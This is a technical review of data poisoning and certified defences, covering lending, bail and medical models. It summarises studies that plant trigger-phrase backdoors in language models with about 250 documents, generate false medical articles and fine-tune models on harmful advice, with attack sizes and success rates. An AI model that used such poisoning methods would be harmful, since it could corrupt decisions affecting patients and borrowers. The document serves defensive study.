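Filters can harm small groups even when nobody has attacked the data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training records come from a minority whose repayment follows a different pattern. A model trained on all the records mostly fits the other 950 and may be wrong about nearly all of the 50. A filter that discards the 5% of records with the highest loss would remove 50 records, possibly all of the minority's.

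Smaller differences also lead to uneven deletion. Suppose 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority default, and the model has no feature that separates the groups. The file then has 95 majority defaults and 20 minority defaults, all with the same high loss. Deleting 50 of these 115 at random removes about 4% of the majority's records and 17% of the minority's. The minority's apparent default rate drops from 40% to 27%, so the lender would underestimate a real risk.

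Chang and colleagues' COMPAS records show the same effect in real data, although the team deleted the hard cases to get a clearer experiment, not as a defence. The deletion cut the share of people with the less common label from about 40% to 18% in the smaller racial group but left it at about 52% in the larger group. A model trained on the filtered records would learn a difference between the groups that the filter had mostly created.

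Filtering out suspect records can worsen the harm to the group under attack. In an artificial example with three groups of 20 genuine records each, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 false records to one group. The false records outnumbered that group's genuine ones and shifted a logistic regression towards fitting the false data. TRIM, a filter that keeps the records that best fit the model, then discarded genuine members of the group and made the damage worse, even though the developer had given TRIM the exact number of false records.

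Defences had mixed results on photographs of faces. With two false records per genuine one, TRIM eliminated a 48-point drop in accuracy for one group, but for another group the drop grew from 24 points to 26. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal calculations, found every false photograph. However, it also removed so many genuine ones that the training set shrank by a quarter, and the drop in the target group's accuracy only fell from 22 points to 19.

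A developer could instead filter each group separately and discard the worst 5% of each. A minority group with 50 records would then lose only two or three. But if an attacker adds ten false records to that group, the filter removes three of the 60, so at least seven false ones stay. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking the model against carefully labelled data from many groups, but this requires the developer to know in advance which groups an attacker might choose.

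### Small, old datasets

Much of this evidence comes from COMPAS, German Credit and Adult, and none of the three is a good substitute for a current bail or lending system. Adult is used to predict income. COMPAS covers rearrest over two years, whereas the Public Safety Assessment predicts what happens before trial. The COMPAS labels are arrests, so uneven policing or falsified records could have distorted the recorded gap between groups before any researcher poisoned the data. An attack that widens the recorded gap might not widen the real one by the same amount.

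The studies also prepared the data differently. Their versions of COMPAS had 5,278, 6,150 or 6,167 people. In German Credit, one team compared men with women, while another compared people aged 25 or under with everyone else. The gaps they report are therefore not comparable across papers.

German Credit is too small to measure moderate effects on a group. In Ruiz Guinazu's experiments, each test set had 200 people. Before any attack, the standard deviation of the parity gap across five test sets was 6.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the model. Chance would explain most of this variation. If 40 of the 200 people belong to the smaller group and the model approves 70% of them, that group's approval rate has a standard error of about seven points.

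None of these experiments attacked a live bail or lending system. Zeng and colleagues note that proprietary data make financial studies hard to reproduce and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks. A lender could get better evidence by poisoning a copy of its own loan file, retraining the model and comparing approval rates for each group. That test would still be imprecise for a district with 40 borrowers.

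## Guarantees for a single decision, since 2020

Neither a comparison of groups, however precise, nor a limit on average error, such as the 2017 certificate for filtered data, can show someone refused a loan or pretrial release whether the false records changed the decision. Such a limit caps the share of wrong decisions but does not identify them, and an attacker can concentrate the errors on a chosen group.

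Since about 2020, researchers have developed certificates for individual decisions. Each certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit, such as ten false records, could have changed the model's answer for a particular person.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

In the best-known method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer divides the training file into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each record belongs to only one part, so adding or deleting it can change only one vote.

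Suppose 50 models, each trained on its own fiftieth of the data, vote 38 to 12 to approve a loan. Every inserted or deleted record can turn at most one approval into a refusal, which narrows the margin by two. After 12 such changes the worst possible vote is 26 to 24, and the lender still approves the loan. A thirteenth change could produce a tie. If the winning answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the number of changes that cannot overturn the decision is

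$$\left\lfloor\frac{a-b-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. For 38 to 12, that gives 12 or 13. Editing an existing record counts as two changes, because the edited version may move to a different part, so the same vote is safe against only six edits.

The proof requires that a record's contents alone determine which part it goes into. Levine and Feizi assign records using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns a record into a number. If the developer dealt out the records in order instead, an attacker could insert one at the top of the file and shift every later record into a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so the developer sorts the records within each part and fixes all random choices. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the formula and aims each false record at a chosen model, because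 the count already allows for that.

The lender can use this certificate without a clean file. The theorem applies to any two files that differ by at most 12 changes, so the lender can count the votes on the file it has and conclude that the clean version would have led to the same decision. The certificate also covers attacks that delete genuine records, which an audit that only removes records cannot cover.

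In the small-district example, each of 50 models would train on about 200 of the 10,000 loans. The ten invented defaults could reach at most ten models, and the district's four genuine defaults at most four more. At least 36 models would therefore train on no defaults from the district and would approve a typical applicant there, so the attack would fail. Like a strong penalty on the weights, voting protects a small group by limiting what the models learn about it. If 14 of 50 real borrowers in the district had defaulted, at least 36 models would again train on none of those defaults, and the lender would approve applicants it should refuse.

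Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. The table shows how many changes they could allow while still certifying the correct answer for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Images added or deleted | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | over 500 | over 600 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The guarantees against changed labels are larger because they assume that the images are genuine. Each model can then learn from all the images, using labels only from its own part of the training data. This assumption suits a hospital that trusts its scans but not its annotators. If a contributor can add whole records, the guarantee for the photographs covers nine images in a training set of 50,000, or 0.018%.

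### When each part is too small

Each of the 50 models is trained on only 2% of the data. A lender with 10,000 loans can give each model about 20 defaults, but a hospital with 2,000 scans can give each model only 40. Splitting the data into fewer parts would weaken the guarantee, because even when all the models agree, it covers at most half as many changes as there are models. To tolerate 100 false records, the lender would need at least 200 models, each with about five defaults.

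Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, measured this loss of accuracy for graph models, which classify the members of a network using their links as well as their features. On Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven subject classes, a single model trained on all the labels was 78.8% accurate. Dividing the labels into 80 parts left each model with about ten labels, and the accuracy of the models' vote fell to about 40%. Dividing the links into more than 50 parts left almost none in each.

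Their remedy is self-training, in which each model predicts further labels or links from the data in its own part, then retrains on its most confident predictions. A false label may corrupt many of those predictions, but they all stay in one part and so affect only one vote. Self-training typically brought accuracy without an attack back to between 70% and 80%. The certificates cover false labels, false links or both.

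A certificate against false links is useful only if it beats a model that ignores links, since no false link can affect that model. Gosch and colleagues met this standard, but their method assumes that linked papers usually belong to the same class. A payment network in which fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers would violate that assumption.

### Random samples and added noise

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the file, and the samples can overlap. If ten of 10,000 loans are false, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The false loans can change at most 18% of the votes, so an approval with 76% of the vote keeps at least 58%.

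These percentages describe the vote of every possible sample. A developer can train models on only some of those samples and has to estimate the rest of the vote, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, note that this chance accumulates as the model makes more decisions. They also report that bagging did worse on CIFAR-10 than training on separate parts of the data. With ten false images, bagging certified the correct answer for under 40% of test images, at a 0.1% error rate, and training on separate parts did so for over 46%. With 20, the figures were under 25% and about 34%.

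Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, uses each record to train several models but fixes in advance which ones. Suppose a developer trains 500 models instead of 50, each still on 2% of the data, so that every record is used in ten of them. If all ten would otherwise vote to approve, a false record meant to cause a refusal can change ten votes in 500, the same 2% as before. But if one of the ten would already vote to refuse, the record can change only nine.

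Suppose this is true for every record and the vote is 380 to 120. Each false record then narrows the margin of 260 by at most 18, so the decision is safe against 14 changes instead of 12 or 13. In the experiments, the share of test images with a certificate rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on the digits, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs, and accuracy without an attack stayed the same. This method requires training many more models.

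Standard certificates for bagging assume that a model is lost once its sample contains a single false record. That is too pessimistic if the attacker can only alter records slightly, for example by changing a scan too little for a radiologist to notice. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add random noise to the sampled records to hide such alterations. An f-divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here the distributions of noisy training samples with and without the attack. For one such measure, the share of votes that can change is at most

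$$\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

where $\Pr(s)$ is the chance that a sample contains $s$ altered records, $r$ is the largest alteration the attacker can make to a record, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. With ten altered records in 10,000, samples of 200 and $r=\sigma$, the limit is 7%, compared with 18% for bagging without noise. But noise also blurs the genuine records, so each model becomes less accurate.

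Rose and Oprea also let the attacker alter the image that the model has to classify, as in a backdoor attack. In tests on handwritten 1s and 7s, their method certified the correct answer for over 45% of test images when slight alterations were allowed in 2% of the training images. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could not certify anything useful when more than 0.5% of the training images could be altered. When the permitted alteration was twice as large, Rose and Oprea's method had almost no advantage over plain bagging. Its certificates cover altered records, but not added or deleted ones. The method required 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

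Differentially private training, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, can also protect single decisions. The developer takes the most common answer among the many models that the random noise could produce. If 90% of those models approve an applicant and the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $k$ false records can raise the share that refuse from 10% to at most $0.1e^{0.05k}$. That share stays below half for up to 32 false records, so the applicant is still approved.

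Under the weaker definition, which allows an extra probability $\delta$, one false record can lower the share of models that approve from $p$ to no less than

$$e^{-\varepsilon}(p-\delta)$$

A training method satisfies this definition for many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at once, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ needs a larger $\delta$. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole curve of pairs, called a privacy profile, and chooses whichever pair gives the strongest guarantee. The method can also combine profiles for separate sources of randomness, so one certificate can cover an attacker who changes both the training file and the input. The paper applies the method to noisy training and to partition voting, again on digits and small photographs.

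### Proofs for every possible training set

Voting requires the developer to replace one model with many. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a computer can sometimes prove that an ordinary tree's decision is safe. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, assume that an attacker may have added up to $n$ records to the file. The clean file is therefore the current one with up to $n$ records removed, and the decision is safe if every such file leads to the same answer.

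Checking each possible file separately is rarely feasible. With 1,000 records and up to ten false ones, there are about $10^{23}$ possible files. The researchers' tool, Antidote, works with counts instead. In a small example, a tree asks one question about 13 records, and nine of them fall on the same side as the new case. Seven of the nine are white and two are black, so the tree answers "white". If up to two of the 13 are false, the true share of white records on that side is lowest when both false ones are white (5 of 7, or 71%) and highest when both are black (7 of 7). The tree's question remains the best choice whichever one or two records are removed. Antidote can therefore prove that the answer is "white" for all 92 possible files without building a tree for each.

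In larger trees, removing records can change which question is best, so Antidote must track several possible trees. It computes a range for each quantity and uses the worst value in each range, even when no single attack could produce all those values together. Its proofs of safety are always correct, but it may find no proof for a decision that is safe.

Antidote produced proofs on two medical datasets, one of 830 breast masses found by mammography and one of 569 breast tumours. The trees classified about 81% to 83% of test cases correctly on the first and 91% to 95% on the second. With trees three questions deep and about 0.5% of the records false, attempted proofs took an average of 0.2 seconds on the first dataset, which has five features, and 26 seconds on the second, which has 30. With trees two questions deep and a dataset of 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, the tool proved 38 of 100 test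 decisions safe against 64 false records, also about 0.5%. On a black-and-white version of those images, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds for trees one question deep to 933 seconds for trees four questions deep.

Two years later, *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended the method to missing records and wrong labels. A user can also restrict the suspected errors to one group, for example by assuming that up to 1% of the women in a dataset wrongly received a poor evaluation.

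If a branch of the tree has $N$ records, $c$ of them with a given label, and up to $m$ more may be missing, the label's true share lies between

$$\frac{c}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{c+m}{N+m}$$

This would have exposed the problem in the diabetes data, where only four children were left, three of them readmitted. If a tree had a separate branch for children and the auditor allowed for 20 missing records, the readmission rate in that branch could be anywhere from 12.5% to 96%. The prediction could not be certified, so the auditor would know not to rely on it. Meyer and colleagues also found that the share of people whose decisions they could certify differed between demographic groups on some datasets.

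### Wrong labels in mortgage and income data

For linear regression, the worst set of wrong labels can be found exactly. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use the fact that a person's predicted score is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,y_i$$

The weights $z_i$ depend only on the features, so if the labels are 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, correcting a wrong label changes the score by twice that record's weight. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.30, any score above zero means approval, and the three approvals that help the applicant most have weights of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. Reversing the first two lowers the score to 0.02, and reversing the third as well lowers it to −0.06. The decision is safe against two wrong labels but not three. The effects of label changes add up, so they cannot mask each other as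 the effects of extra records can.

The researchers applied this to a US register of mortgage applications, labelled by whether the lender approved the loan, and to census-type data on whether people in Wisconsin earned over $50,000. The table shows the share of test cases whose prediction could not change, whichever labels were wrong.

| Wrong labels, share of training set | Mortgage approval | Income | Digits 1 and 7 |
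|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.5% | 79.4% | 67.8% | 93.1% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

With 1% of the training labels wrong, the decision could be reversed for 38.7% of mortgage applicants if the most damaging errors were chosen separately for each applicant. The labels that matter most differ from person to person, so any one set of errors would probably reverse far fewer decisions. Still, guarantees fail at much lower rates of label error on financial data than on images of digits, so results on digits are a poor guide to financial data. A stronger penalty on the model's weights protected more decisions from label errors but lowered accuracy.

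Meyer and colleagues also compared groups in income data from five states. In every state except Wisconsin, predictions for men were safe more often than predictions for women, sometimes by over 20 percentage points. No prediction was safe when any 12% of the labels could be wrong, but over 60% were safe at the same error rate when only high-income labels of white people could be wrong. Restricting the errors to one group generally increased the share of safe predictions more for the other group.

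### Limits on every weight

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate a lower and an upper limit for every weight in a neural network and carry these limits through training. They call the method Abstract Gradient Training. They use limits because neural networks have neither the simple counts of a tree nor the exact formula of linear regression.

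Both limits start at the weight's initial value. For each batch of records, the method works out the lowest and highest average gradient, $g_L$ and $g_U$, that could result from up to $n$ poisoned records in this batch and from any earlier poisoning. If the attacker can add arbitrary records, the developer must also clip the gradients, or there would be no highest value. With a step size of $\alpha$, the limits then become

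$$\theta_L\leftarrow\theta_L-\alpha g_U,\qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-\alpha g_L$$

The trained weights lie within the final limits whatever the attacker did. If every set of weights within those limits gives a patient the same diagnosis, the attacker cannot have changed that diagnosis.

The limits widen partly because the calculation treats each weight and its gradient as if they could vary independently. Suppose training moves a single weight a tenth of the way towards a target at every step, and poisoning has created a gap of 0.01 between its lowest and highest possible values. In reality, the next step shrinks the gap to 0.009, because the higher value moves down more. The calculation pairs the higher value with the gradient of the lower one, so the calculated gap grows to 0.011. After 50 steps, the real gap would be 0.00005 and the calculated one 1.17.

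The method also chooses the $n$ most harmful records separately for each weight, which widens the limits, although no attacker could use a different set for every weight. Deeper networks and longer training widen them further. To get useful guarantees, developers therefore often have to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than they normally would.

In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to separate normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest disease class, drusen. They then retrained the last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them drusen scans that they assumed an attacker could tamper with. The certified accuracy, meaning the accuracy that the model keeps under any attack within the budget, stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could change about 600 labels per batch (10% of the batch, or 20% of the drusen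 scans). When the attacker could alter pixels instead, slight changes to about 500 scans were enough to remove the benefit. The budget applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset, so it cannot be compared directly with the counts for partition voting.

In tests on digits with changed labels, Abstract Gradient Training never gave a better guarantee than partition voting. But partition voting used 3,000 models, while Abstract Gradient Training analyses one ordinary model and typically takes less than twice the normal training time. A later version by Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), described in *Abstract Gradient Training*, uses optimisation software to calculate tighter limits and also covers removing a person's records at their request.

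### Attackers who watch the model learn

A lender that updates its model all year lets a contributor see how the model responds before sending the next records. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give a guarantee against an attacker who sees every update. Each new record is false with a fixed probability, and the attacker chooses its contents from a permitted range. If $\theta$ is the model before an update, $\theta'$ the model after it, and $\ell$ the loss the attacker wants to raise, the long-run average loss is at most

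$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}[h(\theta')]-h(\theta)+\ell(\theta)\Big\}$$

where $z$ is the false record and $h$ is any function the developer chooses. Over a long period the rises and falls in $h$ cancel out, which leaves only the average loss, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The developer looks for the $h$ that makes this maximum smallest.

Suppose a lender keeps a running estimate of the default rate and moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new outcome. The true rate is 10%, 1% of the reports are false, and the attacker wants a high estimate. With $\ell(\theta)=\theta$ and $h(\theta)=\theta/\eta$, the limit is $0.01\times1+0.99\times0.1=10.9\%$. The attacker can reach this limit by reporting a default every time, so watching the estimate doesn't help. Watching can help an attacker who wants the estimate to be wrong in either direction, because each false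 report can push the estimate further in the direction it has already drifted.

Bose and colleagues worked out such limits for averages and for linear models that make yes-or-no decisions. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, an account from ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, describes a test on 50 artificial bell-curve datasets. The researchers tuned the defence on ten of them, and under attack it estimated the averages much more accurately than undefended training did. But a limit on the long-run average does not protect a person whose application arrives when the attack is doing more damage than average.

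Partition voting does protect that person if the lender retrains every model from scratch, because the decision then depends only on the current file and not on how the attacker chose its contents. The attacker can still reach the guarantee's limit gradually. A contributor who adds one false record a month will have made 13 changes after 13 months, which may be enough to overturn the 38 to 12 vote.

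### Robust decisions that are wrong

A decision can have any of these certificates and still be wrong. If police records overstate rearrests in one neighbourhood, all 50 models can learn the same error and vote 50 to 0 against releasing a defendant who lives there. That decision would be safe against at least 24 changes, the strongest guarantee that 50 models can give. To challenge it, the defendant would need evidence about the police records.

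A certificate also cannot show that the assumed budget is realistic. A budget of 12 records may suit a lender worried about a few fraudulent applicants, but a bank that supplies 500 loans could falsify all of them. The general version of the voting theorem by Gosch and colleagues offers a possible remedy, because its budget can be measured in whatever units the developer keeps together. If the lender assigned all of a contributor's records to the same part, a vote of 38 to 12 would be safe against 12 dishonest contributors, however many records each one sent. This would work only if contributors could not invent extra identities. A model trained on a part dominated by one large bank might also be poor.

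Meyer and colleagues point out that deciding which errors to allow for is a value judgement. An auditor who suspects pay discrimination can assume that the data understate what women should earn or that they overstate what men should earn, and the choice changes whose predictions are safe. For decisions that fail the test, they suggest a human review, withholding the model's answer, or giving the person the most favourable answer in the possible range. They doubt that the last option is practical when a lender has limited money. With 1% of the labels in doubt, up to 38.7% of the mortgage applicants in their data could qualify for it.

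## Poisoned medical images, language models and table models, since 2021

Researchers tested most of these certificates on images of digits, small photographs and short tables. Hospitals now use much larger models to read scans, draft clinical notes and suggest diagnoses. Almost no developer could afford to train a large language model 50 times on separate parts of its data, so it matters how much poisoned data such a model can tolerate without that protection.

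In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) review 41 studies and claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, however large the training set is. In their opening example, an insider at a hospital network adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million (0.025%), and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Nobody notices for years because the errors look like existing inequalities in care.

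This invented example combines two attacks that differ in difficulty. In an ordinary backdoor, the 250 scans carry a small mark that no genuine scan has, so the model can learn that marked scans are healthy without getting any genuine scan wrong. Making the model miss cancer in a group of real patients is harder, because the training set also contains genuine scans of that group's cancers, labelled as cancer. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, and the attacker adds 250 similar scans labelled healthy. A model that could not tell the two kinds apart would still put the chance of cancer at 2,000 in 2,250, or 89%. With only 200 genuine scans, the figure would be 44%. Neither figure depends on the size of the whole collection.

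The best evidence that dataset size doesn't matter comes from language models.

### False medical articles

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection. Most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, a moderated library of research, but a significant part comes from ordinary web pages. An attacker could put false articles online and wait for a developer to collect them.

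The team used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. According to the paper's supplement, they trained models with 1.3 billion weights on data in which these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the tokens, and models with 4 billion weights on data in which they replaced as little as 0.001%. To measure harm, they gave each model the beginning of a sentence about a medical topic, such as the risks of a treatment, and reviewed hundreds of the completed passages by hand.

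The lowest poisoning rate that significantly increased harm was 0.001% of training tokens. According to the researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

This effect is modest, but it took very little text and, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger, so it could reach anyone who asks about vaccines. The 0.001% rate is a little misleading because very little of a general collection is about vaccines, so the false articles made up a much larger share of the training text on that subject. Similarly, the ten invented defaults were 0.1% of the loan file but a fifth of the district's loans.

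The poisoned models that Alber and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers use for medical language models, whereas the warfarin model attacked in 2018 made obvious errors. The test set of one of these benchmarks, MedQA, has 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, and few of them are likely to concern any one poisoned topic.

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, instead blame the style of the questions. They say exam questions mostly test recall, and they expect a poisoned model's faulty reasoning to show when the model has to work through a complex case. They offer no experiment to support this, and a harder test would still need cases about the poisoned topic.

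Alber and colleagues also tried to repair their poisoned models. They told one to follow the best medical evidence and, in a separate test, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts before it answered. They took another, whose original training data was 0.1% poison, and trained it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced the harm. The first two might work better in a commercial product, because commercial models are trained to follow instructions and these were not.

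### Checking answers against known facts

Their more successful defence checks what the model writes. GPT-4 breaks each passage into three-part statements, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". A program then looks for each statement's closest match in a knowledge graph, a list of 416,302 such statements about 21,706 medical concepts, compiled automatically from PubMed. If the graph doesn't contain the statement, the program flags it as potentially harmful. The program handles negatives separately, so it accepts "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" because the graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for that condition.

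The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 85.7%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The supplement also reports that the check classified 78.1% of passages correctly. The three percentages are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 score of 83%. If a hospital's model wrote 10,000 passages, 100 of them harmful, a check with the same error rates would catch 92 of the harmful ones and raise about 5,600 false alarms.

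The knowledge-graph check also misses some kinds of harm because of how it works. A three-part statement has no place for a dose or a patient's age, so the right drug in a dangerous amount could pass. If the model leaves out a warning, there is no false statement to find. A correct new treatment may be missing from the graph and cause a false alarm. The poison also stays in the model, so every answer needs checking for as long as the hospital uses the model.

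### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Few hospitals train a language model from scratch. They or their suppliers usually fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which attackers can also poison.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on real patient notes paired with harmful advice. The advice discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations, or called for unnecessary scans. Some hospitals and clinics would benefit from the unnecessary scans because they earn more when they do more of them. The table compares each model with a version fine-tuned on sound advice.

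| Model | Recommends vaccine, clean → poisoned | Recommends dangerous drugs, clean → poisoned | Recommends MRI scan, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

These effects are far larger than the 4.8% from false web articles, but a far larger share of the training data was poisoned. The harm grew with that share, and Yang and colleagues say the attack needs a substantial number of poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. A contractor who prepares the whole fine-tuning set could supply that many, but an outsider hardly could.

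Scores on three medical benchmarks again changed little, although Yang and colleagues slightly understate the differences. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, GPT-4o scored 67.7% after clean fine-tuning for the drug task and 61.2% after poisoned fine-tuning, a gap of about three standard errors. But the clean models for the other two tasks scored 61.6% and 64.3%, so a buyer who saw only the poisoned model's score would have no reason to suspect it.

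Poisoning did leave a trace in the models' weights. Fine-tuning often trains small added matrices instead of the full model, and in Llama-3.3 the largest entries of these matrices grew with the share of poisoned training data. Shrinking those entries cut the rate of X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but helped less with other tasks. An auditor would need the weights to look for this trace, and OpenAI does not release them for GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

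### A trigger phrase and 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether more clean data protects a model. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, usually on about 20 tokens of text per weight. At that ratio, the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup with three random seeds. They trained 72 models in total, including some on half or double the usual amount of text.

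The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase, and write normally otherwise. Each document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and a run of random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in large and small models. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

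In further tests, the researchers trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

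None of these behaviours was medical. An attacker would have little reason to make a diagnostic tool produce gibberish, except to disable it. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that a more complex behaviour might need more data. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages, in which developers turn a model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

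### Fixed number or fixed share

Kearns and Li's theorem and the stability bound for logistic regression depend on the poisoned share instead. A small calculation shows how both patterns can arise. Suppose $m$ false records carry a mark that no genuine record has, and all have the label the attacker wants. In a penalised logistic regression, the weight $w$ that the model gives the mark satisfies

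$$m\,[1-p(w)]=n\lambda w$$

where $n$ is the size of the file, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $p(w)$ is the forecast for a typical marked case. Suppose that forecast would be 10% without the mark, and there are 250 false records. With $\lambda=0.001$, the mark raises the forecast to 84% in a file of 10,000 records but to only 12% in a file of a million. The larger file dilutes the poison, because the penalty has a fixed strength relative to the average loss. But developers often use a weaker penalty when they have more data. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.00001 for the larger file, the forecast is 84% again, and only the number of false records matters.

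No genuine record in this example contradicts the false ones, and the same is true of a rare trigger phrase in a language model. Without a trigger, genuine records dilute the false ones. If the lender's file grows tenfold and the small district grows with it, to 400 loans and 40 defaults, ten invented defaults raise the district's default rate from 10% to only 12%. The attacker would need 100 to reach the original 28%. If the file grows because the lender expands into new districts, ten are still enough to reach 28% in the small district.

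So the number of genuine records that contradict the poison matters more than the size of the whole file, which is often a poor guide to that number. This also fits a result from Draganov and colleagues, whose attack makes a language model's output favourable to a chosen subject. The main form of the attack uses no trigger, and the poisoned text got past every data-level screen they tried. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

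The claim by Abtahi and colleagues is therefore plausible for backdoors but too broad for health care AI as a whole. Even for backdoors, the lower figure of 100 is doubtful. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were not enough, though they cite earlier work in which 100 examples succeeded during fine-tuning. In attacks without a trigger, 500 samples could overwhelm the data on a rare disease but have almost no effect on the data for a common one. Similarly, 500 false defendants spread across the 746,525 cases behind the Public Safety Assessment would change the average failure rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

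Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight attack scenarios. In one, an insider alters historical records to favour certain centres in organ allocation. In another, a group books fake appointments so that an AI note-taker fills the hospital's records with invented symptoms. The researchers call these scenarios projections, not documented incidents. They rate their confidence as medium for five, meaning that the support comes from similar studies in related fields, and low for three. They estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, partly because privacy law complicates audits, but no recorded attack supports this estimate either.

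As a defence, they propose running several different models, such as older versions or rival products, and having clinicians review the cases where the outputs differ. This resembles partition voting but lacks its guarantee. Rival language models may have been trained on the same false web pages, so they could give the same wrong answer. Nobody has validated the scheme in a hospital.

### Models that read past cases at the moment of prediction

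A lender or hospital with a small table of past cases can now get predictions from a tabular foundation model without training a model on that table. The foundation model has already learned, mostly from millions of artificial tables, how to infer a pattern from examples. The user gives it the past cases with their outcomes, known as the context, along with a new case, and it predicts the new outcome in one step.

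The past cases in a tabular foundation model's context do the same job as training data. Tampering with them falls outside the usual idea of poisoned training because the model's weights never change, but *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) treats the attack as targeted poisoning under NIST's classification. The attacker wants a wrong prediction for one known case, so they overwrite one to five random rows of the context with exact copies of that case, each with the wrong outcome.

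Alparslan tried this attack on two models, TabICL and TabPFN, with 30 datasets and at most 2,400 rows of context. The table shows how often the attack reversed a correct prediction.

| Data | TabICL, one copy | TabICL, three copies | TabPFN, one copy | TabPFN, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 3% | 90% | 15% | 73% |
| Breast tumours | 43% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
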